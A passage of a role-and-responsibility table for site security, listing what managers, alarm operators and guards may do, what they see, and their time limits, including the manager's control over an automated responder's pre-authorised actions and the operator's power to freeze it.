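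| Manager | Decide what the responder may do alone, and set its caps | Signs the list of pre-authorised actions and can withdraw any of them | Wrongful actions, who noticed them and how long reversal took | Monthly, and before any new version |
| Manager | Repair broken equipment and arrange substitutes | Has a repair budget and can give orders to both the equipment and guard contractors | A daily list of faults, grouped by area | Substitute in place the same shift, repair begun within 24 hours |
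| Operator | Assess alarms and decide whether to raise the alarm | Can send guards, lock doors against entry and call the police without asking | Current camera images, the sensor's record and tonight's faults | 20 seconds with working cameras; otherwise send a guard at once |
| Operator | Stop a wrong automatic response | Can freeze the responder without asking | A live list of its actions and the alarm behind each one | 220 seconds, with a cap of 20 isolations to limit the damage meanwhile |
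| Guard | Go to the alarm, look and report | Can enter every area on the route and call for help | The location, the type of sensor and any cancellation | 180 seconds to cross the site |
| Guard | Protect people and keep the intruder from getting further | Has written rules on the use of force and a key to every door on the route | Whether anyone has seen a weapon, and which staff are in the area | Backup leaves as soon as the operator confirms an intruder |
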